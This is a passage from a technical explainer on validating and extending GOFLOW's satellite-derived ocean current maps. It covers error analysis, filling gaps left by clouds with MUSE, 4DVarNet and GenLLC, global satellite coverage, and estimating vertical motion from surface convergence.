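Ship data can settle whether the detail is accurate. Researchers would compare the ship's currents first with the full GOFLOW map and then with a smoothed copy. If *S* is the strength of the true small-scale current, *D* the strength of GOFLOW's small-scale current and *r* the correlation between them, the small-scale error of the full map is

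error = √(S² + D² − 2rSD)

The smoothed map has no small features, so its error is *S*. Adding GOFLOW's small features reduces the error only if *r* is greater than *D*/(2*S*), which is 0.5 when those features are as strong as the real ones.

Suppose both strengths are 0.10 m/s. The smoothed map then has an error of 0.10 m/s. Adding the detail reduces the error to 0.08 m/s if the correlation is 0.7, but increases it to 0.12 m/s if the correlation is 0.3. Even at 0.3, the detail contains some real information, and a user could benefit from it by weakening the small features to 30% of their strength. This would reduce the error to 0.095 m/s, though the map would look blurrier.

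New satellite methods could provide this kind of test over a wide area. In *Ocean surface currents directly imaged from space*, Rascle, Almar and colleagues (2026) measured currents at kilometre scale by tracking surface waves with a pair of optical satellites. Their method does not use temperature or the geostrophic formula, and it measures close to the surface, so the depth mismatch should be small. They found that the divergence of fronts and internal waves is concentrated at scales below 5 km. This is a problem for GOFLOW's divergence maps, because a feature of that size covers only about two pixels and LLC4320 cannot simulate it well. GOFLOW may locate a zone of sinking water correctly but greatly underestimate how fast the surface water converges there.

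### How to check the maps in a new region

Good results in the Gulf Stream would not guarantee good results elsewhere, especially where currents are slow or temperature contrasts are weak. A reasonable check for a new region would go as follows.

1. Match the data before looking at the results. Take the GOFLOW map nearest in time to each ship measurement, average the ADCP data to the size of a pixel, and leave out places that clouds hid in any of the three images. Count separate days and eddies as well as measurements. Five days at sea produce 1,440 five-minute averages, but they may cover only a handful of eddies.

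2. Calculate the errors in speed and direction, along with any average bias. Speed alone is not enough, because a current of 0.3 m/s in exactly the wrong direction has no speed error. Direction means little in very slow water, where a sideways error of 0.05 m/s turns a current of 0.05 m/s by 45° but a current of 1 m/s by only 3°. Do the same for altimetry, to see whether GOFLOW is an improvement.

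3. Separate the errors by scale, for instance into features larger than 50 km, from 10 to 50 km, and smaller than 10 km. For each group, give the strength of GOFLOW's currents relative to the measured ones and the correlation between the two. The scale at which the correlation falls below about 0.5 is a good measure of the map's real resolution.

4. Test vorticity and divergence separately. Three buoys released in a triangle give a direct estimate of divergence, which is the rate at which the triangle's area grows divided by the area. If the area shrinks by 10% in an hour, the divergence is about −0.1/3,600, or −2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per second. Measurements from ships are noisier. Random errors of 0.02 m/s at two points 5 km apart produce an error of about 0.06*f*. In the simulated sea southwest of Africa, typical values at a depth of 53 m were 0.27*f* for vorticity and 0.09*f* for divergence, so that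 much noise would be tolerable for the first but not for the second.

5. Compare the maps with drifting buoys that played no part in training or adjusting the method. *Drift Field Net* (2026), which describes a network for predicting drift, ranks GPS-tracked buoys among the most direct and accurate sources of surface currents. Buoys that have lost their drogues need separate treatment. If they drift downwind relative to GOFLOW's currents and the other buoys do not, the wind on the buoys is probably to blame, not the map.

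6. Report the results by season and by temperature contrast. Submesoscale currents are strongest in winter, and false fronts from sun-warmed water are likeliest in summer. For contrast, the groups could be gradients below 0.01 K per km, from 0.01 to 0.1, and above 0.1. If the errors are small only in the last group, users should see the maps only where the contrast is that strong.

The last step requires year-round measurements, which a single research cruise cannot provide. Such measurements already exist for the Gulf Stream. The container ship *Oleander* has carried an ADCP on its weekly run between New Jersey and Bermuda since 1992, crossing the stream twice a week in every season.

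## Filling gaps left by clouds and covering other oceans

GOFLOW can estimate currents only where GOES-East has a clear view of the sea, whereas the *Oleander* measures the Gulf Stream in almost any weather. *Multi-satellite U-Net for high-resolution sea surface temperature reconstruction* (Zhao, Goh and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of weather observations from 1954 to 2008 that put cloud cover over the ocean at up to 68%. The universities' releases and the descriptions of GOFLOW's data and code records do not give a cloud-cover figure for the Gulf Stream.

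GOFLOW needs three clear images in a row, so clouds hide more of the sea from it than a cloud-cover figure suggests. For a pixel that is clear 32% of the time, all three hourly images would be clear only 3% of the time (0.32³) if cloud cover changed at random each hour, and 32% of the time if it stayed the same for the two hours. Real clouds fall between these extremes. Gaps also degrade estimates near their edges, because vorticity and the flow along a front both depend on neighbouring pixels.

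### How gaps distort averages

If cloud hid the sea at random, an average over the clear pixels would be noisier but not too high or too low. Cloud varies with the season, however, and so do submesoscale currents. Suppose that typical vorticity is 0.4*f* in winter, when the sky is clear 20% of the time, and 0.2*f* in summer, when it is clear 40% of the time. The true average is 0.3*f*. Averaging all the clear pixels gives

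(0.2 × 0.4*f* + 0.4 × 0.2*f*) / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.27*f*

because summer supplies two-thirds of the data. This is easy to fix by averaging each season separately and then combining the two.

Cloud that is more common over fronts is much harder to correct for. Martin and colleagues mention an emerging role for submesoscale currents in atmospheric convection, the rising of warm air that forms many clouds. Suppose fronts occupy 2% of the sea and are clear 20% of the time, while the rest is clear 40% of the time. Fronts then make up about 1% of the clear pixels, and an estimate of how much water sinks at fronts would be about half what it should be. Researchers could correct the estimate only if they knew how often cloud had hidden fronts. Cloud masks that misclassify fronts as cloud make the problem worse.

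Storms cause a similar bias. Strong winds and thick cloud often arrive together, so GOFLOW will tend to miss the currents a storm drives while it is overhead.

### Rebuilding the temperature image

One remedy is to fill in the missing temperatures before estimating the currents. Zhao and colleagues' network, MUSE (Multi-satellite U-Net for SST Estimation), does this by combining infrared images, which are sharp but have gaps, with microwave images, which are blurred but almost free of gaps. It takes two days of images, spaced six hours apart. Wherever cloud hides the infrared view, the program inserts the microwave temperature. A U-Net then sharpens these patches using infrared images from before and after the cloud passed, and returns a complete map for the middle of the two days.

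Zhao and colleagues trained MUSE on temperatures from the LLC4320 simulation, overlaid with real cloud patterns. They tested it on two months of the simulation held out from training, then on real satellite images, where they hid some clear pixels and checked how well MUSE restored them.

| Test | Error in temperature | Error in temperature gradient | Correlation for features under 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
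| Simulation, infrared only | 0.080 °C | 0.012 °C per km | 0.86 |
| Simulation, infrared and microwave | 0.035 °C | 0.010 °C per km | 0.95 |
| Real images, Pacific off California | 0.178 °C | 0.038 °C per km | 0.69 |
| Real images, western Mediterranean | 0.133 °C | 0.027 °C per km | 0.79 |

Errors on real images were about four times as large as in the simulation, partly because of sensor noise and partly because the team had to hide extra pixels for the test.

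The error in the gradient matters most for GOFLOW. If the true gradient is 0.10 °C per km and the rebuilt image shows 0.13, the temperature equation gives a speed across the front that is 23% too low. That would be acceptable for many purposes, but the gradient is often weaker than 0.10 °C per km, and the same 0.03 °C per km error then lowers the speed by a larger percentage.

MUSE would also need changes before GOFLOW could use its maps. The maps are six hours apart, and water moving at 0.5 m/s travels 11 km in that time. An hourly version could use the frequent infrared images from GOES-East, but the microwave sensors are on low-orbiting satellites that cannot observe one place continuously.

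Persistent cloud is the hardest case. In a simulated part of the Indian Ocean, cloud covered a cold eddy about 50 km wide for 78% of the two days. Using infrared alone, the network estimated the eddy to be 0.5 °C too warm. Adding microwave data corrected this, because the eddy was about two microwave cells wide. An eddy 10 km wide would fit inside one cell and could easily disappear. Zhao and colleagues also tried extending the input from two days to three, but the errors in the gradient rose slightly.

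GOFLOW would use rebuilt temperatures in the same way as measured ones, so its maps would need to mark the rebuilt pixels. The amount of cloud is a useful guide to the quality of those pixels. Off California, its rank correlation with MUSE's error was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the disagreement between overlapping patches of the map, another possible warning sign.

### Adding sea surface height

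Radar altimeters measure sea height through cloud, so they can provide information where infrared temperature is missing. NeurOST, an earlier product from Martin's team, combines the tracks of conventional altimeters with gap-free temperature maps. Its network was trained on past satellite observations, so it doesn't inherit LLC4320's errors. Its grid spacing is a tenth of a degree, but south of Africa it resolves only wavelengths longer than 90–120 km. It can therefore show a large eddy under a cloud, but not the small fronts around it.

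Fablet, Le Sommer and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion of sea surface currents from satellite-derived SST-SSH synergies with 4DVarNets*, tried to recover more detail in a simulated part of the Gulf Stream. Their method, 4DVarNet, looks for the sea heights and currents *x* that make this total as small as possible:

U(x) = λ₁‖x − y‖² + λ₂‖g(x) − h(z)‖² + γ‖x − Φ(x)‖²

The first term is the mismatch with the measured heights *y*, counted only where a satellite took measurements. The second compares features of the estimated state with features of the temperature map *z*. The networks *g* and *h* learn which features to compare, so no equation linking temperature to current is needed. The last term uses Φ, a U-Net that has learned how the sea normally looks and changes, and grows when *x* departs from that. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the balance between the terms. Another network then improves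 the estimate in 5 to 15 steps.

The table shows how much of the variation in the true simulated currents each method reproduced.

| Method and data | Velocity | Vorticity | Strain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard altimetry map | 84% | 54% | 25% | 0% |
| U-Net, height and temperature | 93% | 79% | 72% | 20% |
| 4DVarNet, height only | 94% | 86% | 81% | 12% |
| 4DVarNet, height and blurred temperature (1/4°) | 96% | 87% | 82% | 30% |
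| 4DVarNet, height and sharp temperature (1/20°) | 97% | 92% | 87% | 47% |

Temperature data helped most with divergence, which can't be calculated from geostrophy. Once the method had detailed temperature data, SWOT's sea surface height measurements added little. Removing them lowered the figure for divergence only from 46.9% to 46.3%.

But this test didn't include gaps left by clouds, because Fablet and colleagues gave the method a complete temperature map every day. With real clouds, the available temperature data would be closer to the quarter-degree microwave maps, so 30% is a more realistic figure for divergence than 47%. Even 30% may be optimistic, since the simulated measurements had no noise. The team left applying the method to real data for later work.

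4DVarNet is also much coarser than GOFLOW. It worked with daily averages, and even with sharp temperature data it resolved changes no shorter than about 2.5 days and features no smaller than 0.6–0.8 of a degree (very roughly 70 km). It could provide a good background for GOFLOW's gaps, but a combined map would have visibly smoother currents under every cloud.

### Why a single best estimate blurs

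Better networks will not remove all of this smoothing, because a blurred map has the smallest average squared error when an eddy's position is uncertain. The pointwise loss in GOFLOW's training causes blurring for the same reason. Suppose a cloud hides a small eddy with currents of 0.4 m/s, which is equally likely to be in any of four separate places. The estimate with the smallest average squared error has an eddy in all four, each with currents of 0.1 m/s, and together they have only a quarter of the real eddy's energy.

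In *Simulation-Informed Deep Learning for Enhanced SWOT Observations of Fine-Scale Ocean Dynamics*, Cutolo, Granero-Belinchon and colleagues (2025) saw similar smoothing when they removed noise from simulated SWOT data. A U-Net trained to minimize this type of error smoothed the data too much and lost some of the small-scale energy.

An ensemble, a set of possible maps, avoids the blur. Out of 20 maps, about five would show the eddy in each possible place, always at full strength. A user could see that an eddy is present and that each position has about a 25% chance of being right. Where the data determine the eddy's position, all 20 maps would show it in the same place.

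However, each map in the ensemble will usually be less accurate than the blurred one. In this example, its average squared error is twice as large, the same penalty for realistic detail as in GOFLOW's training. Treating any one of the maps as a measurement would be a mistake.

To estimate the energy under a cloud, researchers should calculate it for each map and then average the results, because averaging the maps first brings back the blur.

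### How GenLLC generates possible oceans

Martin and colleagues' method, GenLLC (August 2026), produces such ensembles. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to examples from LLC4320, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new example, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at each of 196 steps. Different starting noise produces a different but equally plausible sea.

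Each training example is a sequence of five frames, each a 12-hour average, over an area about 400 km across. The frames contain sea height, temperature, salinity and the two components of the current 15 m down. From them, the model learns how these quantities are related and how eddies move, merge and split. A single network had not worked well for both heavy and light noise, so the team trained one to remove heavy noise, which mainly determines the large features, and another to remove light noise, which fills in the small ones.

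So far this would only produce imaginary seas. To make them match the real one, the program adds a correction at every step:

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

Here *x* is the whole film and *y* is the satellite data. The term on the left is the direction of change that makes the film more probable given the data. It is the sum of a term from the diffusion model, which moves the film towards seas like those in LLC4320, and a term that moves it towards the measurements.

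For a single temperature, the push towards the measurement is the difference between the measured and predicted values, divided by the square of the allowed error. If Meteosat measures 18.6 °C, the predicted value in the film is 18.0 °C and the allowed error is 0.3 °C, the push is 0.6/0.3² = 6.7. The program allows larger errors early on, while the film is still mostly noise. An allowed error of 0.6 °C would reduce the push in this example to 1.7.

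Pixels under cloud have no measured infrared temperature, so they provide no such push. But the pushes from clear pixels pass back through the network, which has learned how the parts of the film are related, so they also change the hidden temperatures, the currents and the other frames. For example, a front that appears in Meteosat's images on Monday evening limits where the front can be under Tuesday's cloud.

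SWOT guides the heights in the same way along its strips, and conventional altimeters do so along their narrower tracks. GenLLC also uses several coarse maps, including NeurOST and microwave temperatures. Before comparing the film with one of these maps, the program blurs a copy of the film to the map's resolution. The comparison then keeps large features in the right places without penalizing small ones that the map cannot show.

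### Testing GenLLC

Martin and colleagues first tested GenLLC on simulated satellite data, with realistic gaps, from two months of LLC4320 that they had excluded from training. They generated 20 versions of each of 22 films in the Agulhas Return Current, south of Africa. The versions had realistic amounts of detail down to the simulation's grid size, but their average was smoother, as expected.

To judge accuracy, the team used a score that takes account of the whole ensemble, the continuous ranked probability score:

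CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ average |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are values from the ensemble, *y* is the true value, and the second average runs over all pairs, including each value with itself. A lower score is better. Suppose the true current is 0.3 m/s and two maps give 0.1 and 0.5 m/s. Their average error is 0.2, and the spread lowers this by 0.1, so the score is 0.1. If both maps gave 0.1 m/s, the average error would be the same, but with no spread the score would be 0.2. The formula therefore penalizes maps that agree with each other but are wrong.

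GenLLC scored better than the coarse satellite maps for height, temperature, salinity and vorticity. But its individual vorticity maps had a larger average error than the geostrophic formula applied to a coarse height map. The gain was in realistic detail and a fair indication of the uncertainty, rather than in the accuracy of any one map.

The team then tested GenLLC on real data from 2024, withholding some satellite measurements to check the results. GenLLC restored hidden temperatures much better than a standard gridded product, but did slightly worse than NeurOST on sea height. Martin and colleagues attribute the sea height result to the test, because withholding whole SWOT passes left large areas with no detailed heights.

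Drifting buoys gave a separate check on the currents. NeurOST's currents were systematically too slow. GenLLC's were too slow by less and included more of the fast currents the buoys recorded. Yet NeurOST had slightly smaller errors at individual points, as smooth maps often do. Neither product could have matched the buoys exactly, because buoys respond to the wind and to changes too quick for GenLLC's 12-hour frames to capture.

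Neither check directly tests whether the smallest reconstructed currents are real. As an indirect test, the team reran GenLLC without the SWOT data or the detailed temperatures. Energy transfer between scales became weaker among submesoscale currents and stronger among mesoscale ones. The detailed data had therefore changed the result, so GenLLC was not simply adding LLC4320's typical small features to a coarse map.

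The simulation still has the most influence where data are missing, which is where a gap-filling method matters most. Martin and colleagues call this the main limitation. If LLC4320 represents some process badly, all the versions may share the mistake, and their close agreement would be misleading. The team filtered out the simulation's overly strong internal tides before training, but SWOT's measurements still contain internal waves. In a test with such waves left in the simulated heights, GenLLC turned some of them into false currents, though its scores barely changed.

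SWOT's measurements are also noisy. Skinner, Callies and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Balanced Ocean Dynamics in SWOT Data*, found that in part of the northwest Atlantic the signal from eddies and fronts exceeds the noise only at wavelengths longer than about 40 km. At shorter wavelengths, a method such as GenLLC has to rely more on temperature and on what it learned from the simulation.

GenLLC has also not yet been shown to map the sea under long spells of cloud. Martin and colleagues chose films in which Meteosat observed at least 30% of the pixels and SWOT at least 15%. This is reasonable for studying how currents exchange energy, but it excludes the cloudiest periods, so averages from these films could still have some of the bias that affects clear-sky maps.

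GOFLOW and GenLLC could work well together. GenLLC's 12-hour temperature averages discard the hourly movement that GOFLOW uses, and GOFLOW cannot carry information into a gap. GenLLC could take in GOFLOW's currents from clear areas as additional measurements. It would have to allow for fairly large errors in these currents, because both methods were trained on LLC4320 and may make the same mistakes. It would also need shorter frames to preserve changes within a few hours.

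### Which satellites cover which oceans

The GOFLOW team is working to improve results under cloud and extend the method worldwide, according to an April 2026 release from the University of Rhode Island. The release gives no timetable. The published code and weights are for the network described in the *Nature Geoscience* paper.

Many of the satellites needed for a global version are already in orbit. In slides for a workshop on measuring winds, Vandal lists American, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese geostationary satellites that together cover the globe, with pixels of 0.5–2 km and a new image every 1 to 10 minutes. GOES-East covers the western Atlantic and GOES-West the eastern Pacific. Japan's Himawari and South Korea's GK-2A cover the western Pacific. China's FY-4 series also covers part of the Indian Ocean, and Europe's Meteosat satellites cover the eastern Atlantic and the seas around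 Africa.

The images are more detailed in some regions than in others. The Meteosat product that Martin's team used has a grid spacing of 0.05°, or about 5.5 km from north to south, so an eddy 10 km wide would cover only about two cells. Newer Meteosat satellites have finer pixels.

Resolution also falls towards the poles, because a satellite above the equator views high latitudes at a steep slant. The table shows how large a pixel that is 2 km wide directly below the satellite becomes at places due north or south of that point.

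| Latitude | East to west | North to south | Length of path through the air, relative to vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.0 km | 2.0 km | 1.0 |
| 38° | 2.1 km | 2.9 km | 1.4 |
| 50° | 2.1 km | 4.0 km | 1.9 |
| 60° | 2.2 km | 5.9 km | 2.7 |

At 60° latitude, a northward current of 0.5 m/s moves water less than a third of a pixel in an hour. The longer path through the air further weakens temperature contrasts. Eddies also tend to be smaller at high latitudes, so finer images would be useful there, but the images become coarser. Judging by pixel size alone, GOFLOW should therefore work best in the tropics and middle latitudes. Low-orbiting satellites take sharper infrared images near the poles, but a single one cannot provide hourly images of the same place.

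### Whether one network can serve every ocean

A network that tracks how patterns move should work in any ocean, since a shift of 1.8 km in an hour is a speed of 0.5 m/s everywhere, but one that relies on the shape of fronts will work less well away from the Gulf Stream.

The clearest problem is the southern hemisphere, where the Coriolis effect turns water to the left. Currents along a front there usually have the warm water on their left, so a network that had learned the opposite pattern from the northern hemisphere would reverse their direction. A simple fix is to flip each southern image from north to south before passing it to the network, then flip the resulting map back and change the sign of the northward current.

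Latitude causes another error, because the same density contrast produces a stronger geostrophic current where *f* is smaller. At 38°, *f* is 2.4 times its value at 15°, so a network that learned at 38° to judge currents only by the strength of fronts would estimate currents at 15° at less than half their true speed. Flipping the images does not help, but training on many latitudes or adding latitude as an input would.

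Salt is harder to deal with. Near large rivers and in very cold seas, it can affect density more than temperature does, so temperature fronts there may be a poor guide to the current or even indicate the wrong direction.

GenLLC's results give some reason to think that a model can work outside its training region. Martin and colleagues used it in an area northwest of its training region, along the path of large eddies that break off from the Agulhas Current. In tests on simulated data, it reproduced the direction and seasonal pattern of the energy transfer between scales there, but underestimated its peak by up to 40%. GOFLOW could have more difficulty, because GenLLC had height data to correct it and the area was in the same hemisphere as its training region.

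LLC4320 covers the whole globe, so GOFLOW's developers could retrain the network on many regions, as Zhao and colleagues did with MUSE. After that training, MUSE's accuracy varied with cloud but showed no other regional pattern. The same may not be true of GOFLOW, because estimating currents is a different task. A good test would be to leave one ocean out of training and measure the error there. If that error were much larger than in the other oceans, GOFLOW would need separate networks for different regions or more varied training data.

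The tandem optical satellites that Almar and colleagues used could help to check a global version of GOFLOW against real data. They have already measured currents near the equator, where geostrophy breaks down and a network trained on the Gulf Stream would be least reliable. But they depend on visible light, so they cannot check currents under cloud.

### Measuring currents by radar

Doppler radar could do so. It sends out microwaves, which pass through cloud, and measures how the sea surface changes their frequency:

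Δf = 2v/λ

Here *v* is the speed of the water towards the radar, λ is the wavelength, and Δf is the change in frequency (not the Coriolis parameter). At a wavelength of 8 mm, a current of 0.1 m/s changes the frequency by 25 hertz. One viewing direction gives only one component of the current, so measuring the full current requires at least two directions. Harmony, a European Space Agency mission, and ODYSEA, a US–French mission concept, are designed to measure surface motion in this way.

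The measurement is difficult because a satellite in low orbit travels at about 7,500 m/s. If the radar points 0.001° away from where the operators think it does, part of the satellite's speed appears as a false current of 0.13 m/s. Waves also move the surface that reflects the signal, and can affect the measurement more than the current does. Operators can check the pointing over land, where the measured speed should be zero, but they need good information on wind and waves to remove the effect of the waves.

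Such radars could measure currents under cloud, which GenLLC or a similar method could combine with GOFLOW's hourly maps. GOFLOW would still be useful because low-orbiting satellites cannot measure the same place every hour. Researchers could also compare the radars' currents in clear and cloudy places on the same day, which would help show how far clear-sky averages are from the truth.

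## Inferring vertical motion from small eddies and fronts

The cloud-free patches of GOFLOW's maps alone contain enough small eddies and fronts to work out how often currents of a given strength occur. According to Pizzo, the maps are the first observations to show asymmetries in vorticity and divergence that researchers had previously documented only in models. Theory links these asymmetries to rising and sinking water.

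Ships and drifting buoys had measured strong vorticity before GOFLOW, so "only in models" goes too far, at least for vorticity. *Statistics of vertical vorticity, divergence, and strain* (Shcherbina, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2013) reports measurements from ship-mounted ADCPs in the North Atlantic in winter. At scales of about 1 km, vorticity was as large as *f*, and the strong values were mostly of one sign. Ohlmann (2017) released drifting buoys in coastal fronts and eddies and measured average vorticity and divergence that could exceed 5*f*. GOFLOW's novelty is its coverage, because a satellite image can include hundreds of kilometres of clear sea at once, while a ship or a cluster of buoys samples a few features.

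### Why the strongest vorticity has the same sign as the Earth's

Vorticity is cyclonic if the water turns the same way as the Earth, which is counterclockwise in the northern hemisphere, and anticyclonic if it turns the other way. Where friction is weak and the current varies little with depth, the total rotation of a patch of water, *f* + ζ, follows

D(f + ζ)/Dt = −(f + ζ) δ

where D/Dt is the rate of change following the water. Convergence makes δ negative, so the rotation speeds up, as it does when a spinning skater pulls in her arms.

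Water at 38°N that starts with no vorticity reaches 1.2*f* after 12 hours of convergence at 0.2*f*, but only −0.5*f* after 12 hours of equally strong divergence. Divergence cannot push the vorticity past −*f*, however long it lasts, whereas convergence has no such limit. Water that reaches stronger anticyclonic vorticity in some other way tends to become unstable and break up.

At fronts, a larger current squeezes warm and cold water together in a process called frontogenesis. The water converges only in narrow strips, which produces thin filaments of strong cyclonic vorticity surrounded by wide areas of weak anticyclonic vorticity. *Lagrangian study of dispersion and transport by submesoscale currents* describes this pattern in earlier observations.

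Skewness measures how lopsided such a distribution is:

skewness = average of (ζ − ζ̄)³ / s³

where ζ̄ is the average vorticity and *s* its standard deviation. Suppose filaments with a vorticity of 0.9*f* cover 10% of the sea, and the rest has −0.1*f*. The average is zero and the standard deviation 0.3*f*, but the skewness is 2.7. A symmetric distribution would have a skewness of zero.

Divergence should be lopsided in the opposite direction from vorticity, with strong convergence in a few places and weak divergence over the rest. In a simulation in *Submesoscale circulation in the Northern Gulf of Mexico* (2015), divergence and vertical velocity near the surface had distributions shaped like vorticity's but skewed the other way. Verma, Pham and Sarkar (2019), in *The submesoscale, the finescale and their interaction at a mixed layer front*, simulated a single front in enough detail to include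 turbulence. Water sank only in thin filaments and where eddies met them, and rose over wide areas inside the eddies. Vertical speeds reached 5 mm/s, or 18 m an hour.

The real sea does not always show this asymmetry. Berta (2020), in *Submesoscale Kinematic Properties in Summer and Winter Surface Flows*, analysed hundreds of buoys released in the northern Gulf of Mexico. Vorticity was strongly skewed in the launches affected by fresh water, but hardly skewed in two others, one in summer and one in winter. Launches in the same season differed from each other as much as the seasons did. A reliable mapping method should therefore find strong asymmetry at some times and almost none at others.

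### Separating fronts from eddies

Vorticity and strain together help to distinguish fronts from eddies. Take a long, straight front, with *x* pointing across it, and assume that nothing changes along it. The definitions of the three quantities then reduce to

ζ = dv/dx, δ = du/dx, σ = √(ζ² + δ²)

If the water only slides along the front, δ is zero and strain equals the size of the vorticity. Any convergence or divergence makes strain the larger of the two. For example, vorticity of 0.6*f* and convergence of 0.3*f* give a strain of 0.67*f*. Strain is zero in the core of an eddy that rotates like a solid disc.

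Fronts therefore lie on or above the line σ = |ζ| on a graph of strain against vorticity, and eddy cores lie below it. Xiao, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing dynamics from sea surface height using neural networks*, used regions of this graph to identify cyclones, anticyclones and fronts in a simulation with a 1 km grid. Adding divergence to the graph shows where water sinks. The strongest convergence should appear above the line, and Martin and colleagues found it there in their GenLLC reconstructions of the currents off South Africa.

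Among GOFLOW's findings, Pizzo mentions the asymmetries in vorticity and divergence, while the University of Rhode Island refers more generally to small, energetic features linked to vertical mixing. The evidence for the combined pattern is indirect. Martin and colleagues compare their divergence at anticyclonic fronts with that from Lenain's team, which suggests that Lenain's team examined something similar. None of these accounts gives a skewness, but anyone can calculate it from the simulated and satellite maps in *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set*.

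### From convergence to sinking speed

Water hardly compresses, so if it flows together horizontally it must move vertically:

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂w/∂z = 0

Here *w* is the upward speed and *z* is height. The first two terms are the divergence, δ. At the surface *w* is practically zero. If δ is the same from the surface down to depth *h*, adding up the equation over that layer gives

w = δh

At 38°N, convergence of 0.2*f* is −1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per second. Over the top 20 m,

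w = −1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 20 = −3.6 × 10⁻⁴ m/s

or about 31 m a day downward. That is several times faster than at a typical mesoscale front, where *Lagrangian study of dispersion and transport by submesoscale currents* gives about 0.01 cm/s, or 9 m a day.

Treating *w* as zero at the surface is safe, because otherwise the sea would have to pile up by 31 m a day. The assumption about depth is much less certain, because satellites can't measure how far down the convergence extends. If the convergence weakens steadily to zero at 20 m, the water there sinks half as fast, at about 16 m a day.

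The convergence also has to last long enough to carry surface water down. The sinking speed increases with depth, from 1.6 m a day at 1 m to 31 m a day at 20 m. Water starting at 10 m would take about 11 hours to reach 20 m, and water starting at 1 m would take 46 hours. A small front may weaken or disappear before then, so a high sinking speed on one hourly map does not mean that surface water has reached the deeper ocean.

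Ventrella, López and Hernández-García (2026), in *Estimating Vertical Ocean Velocity from Horizontal Currents*, tested how well vertical motion can be estimated from the near-surface currents above it. They used a winter snapshot from a simulation of the western Mediterranean with a 500 m grid, training on one area and testing on two others. Near the level of the input currents, a simple linear formula performed about as well as a neural network. At the deepest levels tested, the network did better than the formula in one test area but not in the other, the Alboran Sea. Vertical motion there comes partly from tides and from waves over the seabed, which the local surface current does not determine. Estimates based on GOFLOW would have the same limit even if its surface currents were perfect.

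### How small errors grow

The two terms in the divergence, ∂u/∂x and ∂v/∂y, are usually large and of opposite sign, so they nearly cancel. Ventrella and colleagues point out that small errors in either term can therefore be large compared with the divergence, and that these errors accumulate when researchers add up the divergence over several layers.

To estimate divergence from a map, a program subtracts the currents at points to the west and east, and at points to the south and north:

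δ ≈ (u_east − u_west)/Δ + (v_north − v_south)/Δ

If each of the four values has an independent random error ε, the error in the divergence is 2ε/Δ. The table gives results for points 4 km apart (two pixels on a 2 km grid) and a layer 20 m deep.

| Error in each velocity | Error in divergence | Error in vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | 0.06*f* | 9 m a day |
| 0.02 m/s | 0.11*f* | 17 m a day |
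| 0.05 m/s | 0.28*f* | 43 m a day |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.56*f* | 86 m a day |

An error of 0.05 m/s can hide sinking at 31 m a day, because the current changes by only 0.07 m/s across a 4 km strip with convergence of 0.2*f*. Calculating the divergence from points farther apart does not help with such a narrow strip. It reduces the noise, but it also reduces the signal, because the same change in current is spread over a longer distance.

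The table overstates the error in one respect, because a network's errors at neighbouring points are usually similar and partly cancel when the velocities are subtracted. If the correlation between them is 0.9, an error of 0.05 m/s in each velocity gives an error of 14 m a day in vertical velocity instead of 43. Averaging along a front reduces the noise further. Divergence is still harder to estimate than vorticity. In the surface test by Yaradoddi and colleagues, which used noise-free input, the typical error was 23% of the natural variation for vorticity and 49% for divergence.

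Noise also hides asymmetry. Symmetric random errors widen a distribution without making it lopsided, and so reduce its skewness by a factor of

(1 + s_n²/s²)^(3/2)

where *s_n* is the standard deviation of the noise and *s* that of the real values. Take noise of 0.1*f* and real variations of 0.27*f* in vorticity and 0.09*f* in divergence, the values in Yaradoddi's simulated ocean at a depth of 53 m. The vorticity would keep 82% of its skewness, but the divergence only 30%. Ordinary noise therefore cannot explain the asymmetries that Pizzo reports, though it could make them look weaker than they are.

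### Internal waves that look like sinking water

Internal waves also cause strong convergence, but it soon reverses. An internal tide with a period of 12.4 hours, for example, might produce a peak convergence of 0.2*f* through the top 20 m. Water 20 m down would then sink at up to 31 m a day, the same rate as in the front example, but it would sink only about 5 m before the flow reversed and lifted it back. In a two-hour wave with the same peak convergence, it would sink less than 1 m. On a single hourly map, the front and the wave could look the same.

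Wang, Balwada and Xie (2026), in *Wave-mean decomposition of scale-dependent kinetic energy from surface drifters*, measured how much of the surface motion comes from waves. They used more than a million observations from each of two large buoy releases in the Gulf of Mexico, in summer 2012 and winter 2016. The buoys drifted with roughly the top metre of water.

The team divided each buoy's motion into a slow part and a fast part, with the boundary at a period of 1.5 days. Following the water is important here. At a fixed point, a small eddy drifting past causes rapid changes that look like a wave, but a buoy moving with the eddy records a slower change. For every pair of buoys, the team then squared the difference in velocity and averaged the results by distance:

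D(r) = average of |u₁ − u₂|²

where *r* is the distance between the buoys. A high value means that currents differ a lot over that distance.

In both seasons, fast motions dominated at separations below 5 km and slow motions above 10 km. At scales larger than about 1 km, the slow flow was almost entirely rotational. At smaller scales, divergence and rotation contributed about equally to it.

These results pose a difficulty for GOFLOW because the slow divergence that can move water permanently was strongest, relative to rotation, at scales smaller than a single satellite pixel, and waves dominated the motion at 2–5 km, where the satellite begins to resolve features. Lasting convergence may extend to larger scales in the Gulf Stream, which has stronger fronts than much of the Gulf of Mexico. Martin and colleagues found divergence of up to 0.5*f* at scales of roughly 10 km off South Africa,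 even after averaging over 12 hours. Wang and colleagues also cannot rule out that imperfect filtering produced part of their result below 1 km.

Separating divergence from rotation would not be enough to remove the waves from GOFLOW's maps, because waves also contain rotation. In the winter data, this split suggested that slow, rotating currents dominated at scales above 100 m, but filtering by time showed that waves were at least as strong up to about 3 km.

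Pizzo says that GOFLOW filters out internal waves by its nature. A result from Yaradoddi and colleagues gives some reason for caution, although their network works mainly from sea height. The network reproduced about 44% of the variation in divergence at 53 m, but only 37% of the variation came from motions slower than 13 hours, so it must have reproduced some of the waves.

To check, researchers could use GOFLOW's hourly maps to follow a patch of water for a day or two and average its divergence along the way. Convergence caused by a wave would largely cancel out, while convergence at a lasting front would remain. Averaging at a fixed pixel would work less well, because the current carries the water many kilometres during one tidal cycle. The main practical obstacle is cloud, which would often interrupt the record.

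### What GenLLC found at fronts

Convergence also affects how energy moves between large and small currents. Martin and colleagues calculated this transfer with

Π = −ρ Σ S_ij τ_ij

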